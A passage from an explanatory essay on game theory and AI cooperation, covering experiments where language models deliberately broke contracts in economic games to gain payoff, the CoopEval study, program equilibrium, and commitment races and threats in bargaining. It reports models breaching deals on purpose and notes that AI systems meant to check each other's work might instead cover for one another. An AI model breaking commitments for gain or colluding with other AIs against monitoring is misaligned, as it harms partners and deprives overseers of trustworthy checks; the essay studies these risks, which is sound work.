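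The models were the first to break the contract in 16% to 90% of these games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As a customer, it typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the goods, just as a selfish traveller keeps her money once she has reached town. This left it better off, with an average of 366, compared with 344 for a program that kept its contracts in the same role. The models were no more reliable when contracts were easier to keep, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. An analysis of the models' written reasoning, done partly by a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

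The researchers had told the models only to maximise their own payoff. When they instead told the models not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same party again, breaches fell to between about 3% and 13%, and the models earned less. Sajja and colleagues cite McClennen's resolute choice as one reason keeping a contract can be rational, but their models did not choose resolutely without prompting.

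These games resemble the cash machine more than the desert, because the other party could not inspect a model's disposition before dealing with it and could not refuse the contract. A model therefore gained nothing by being trustworthy, except where its partner could still punish it. The results show that these models do not keep bargains by default when told to pursue their own payoff. The games did not test what the models would do if a partner could read their dispositions first.

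Outside devices seem to work better than promises. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which each player gains by not cooperating while the others do. The models consistently defected when they played a game once with no further arrangements. The researchers then tried repeating the games, showing players each other's records, letting them hand their decisions to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts that attached payments to particular moves. Contracts and mediators were the most effective. Repetition was much less effective when partners kept changing.

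Both successful devices bind the players without requiring anyone to judge a model's character. A contract penalises defection, as a fine would for the traveller, and a mediator chooses the move for a player who has handed over the decision.

### Threats and the race to commit

A driver who can read the traveller can also charge her more. If the ride costs him almost nothing, any fare between a few dollars and nearly $1,000,000 leaves them both better off than no deal. Suppose she can see that he has made himself into someone who will leave behind anyone unwilling to pay $900,000. She then does best to become someone who will pay it. But if he could see that she had already made herself into someone who would never pay more than $5, he would do best to accept $5.

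Program equilibrium has the same problem. Lin and colleagues note that conditional programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself. Many of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a partner yields 5, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0. The first player's program could cooperate 40% of the time with a program that always cooperates with it, and defect against all others. If the second player's program always cooperates with it, she averages 1.2 and the first player averages 4.2. Any other program would get her at most 1. If her program also defects against every program except the first player's, neither player can gain by switching.

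Even fair cooperation between two players can harm somebody else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems meant to check each other's work. Such systems might instead cover for one another, which becomes easier the better they can read each other's dispositions.

When a side can set the terms by visibly committing first, each side has a reason to commit before the other. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger in the LessWrong post *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Suppose two agents can divide $100, and each can either commit immediately to demanding $80 or wait. If only one commits, the other sees the demand and accepts $20. If both wait, they get $50 each. If both commit, they cannot agree and get nothing.

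Let *w* be the probability that the other agent waits. Committing pays 80*w* dollars on average, and waiting pays 50*w* + 20(1 − *w*), so committing is better when *w* is above 0.4. If each agent thinks the other is as likely to wait as not, each expects $40 from committing and $35 from waiting, so both commit and get nothing.

Looking before committing would prevent the clash, but the agent who looks may find that the other has already committed to a demand, and have to settle for $20. Each therefore has a reason to commit before looking, when it knows least about the other. An agent could also decide to ignore whatever it sees. Being able to read others can be a disadvantage, because a threat works only on someone who notices it and responds.

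Updateless choice does not clearly help. An agent that would refuse blackmail whatever it observed gives blackmailers no reason to threaten it. But two updateless agents may disagree about which of them is the blackmailer. Each could adopt a policy of insisting on $80 and never giving in to the other's demands. Both policies might have looked good before either agent knew anything about the other. If the agents then meet, they can end up like Parfit's threat-fulfiller and threat-ignorer, where one ignores the threat and the other carries it out.

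Yudkowsky has suggested a way to make excessive demands unprofitable without always refusing them. An agent that considers $50 fair could accept a demand for $80 with a probability just below 62.5%. The other agent then expects slightly less than $50 from demanding $80, so it would have done better to ask for $50. If the two sincerely disagree about what is fair, they will still often reach a deal, though sometimes they will get nothing.

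This works only if the other agent can tell that the refusal is genuine, and it can be very risky when one side has far more to lose. If the traveller considers $100 a fair fare and the driver demands $900,000, she would have to refuse about 8,999 times in 9,000 to make his demand unprofitable. If she were willing to do that, she would have a good chance of getting a cheap ride from a driver who could see it and had not yet committed himself to his demand. If he had already committed himself, she would almost certainly die in the desert.
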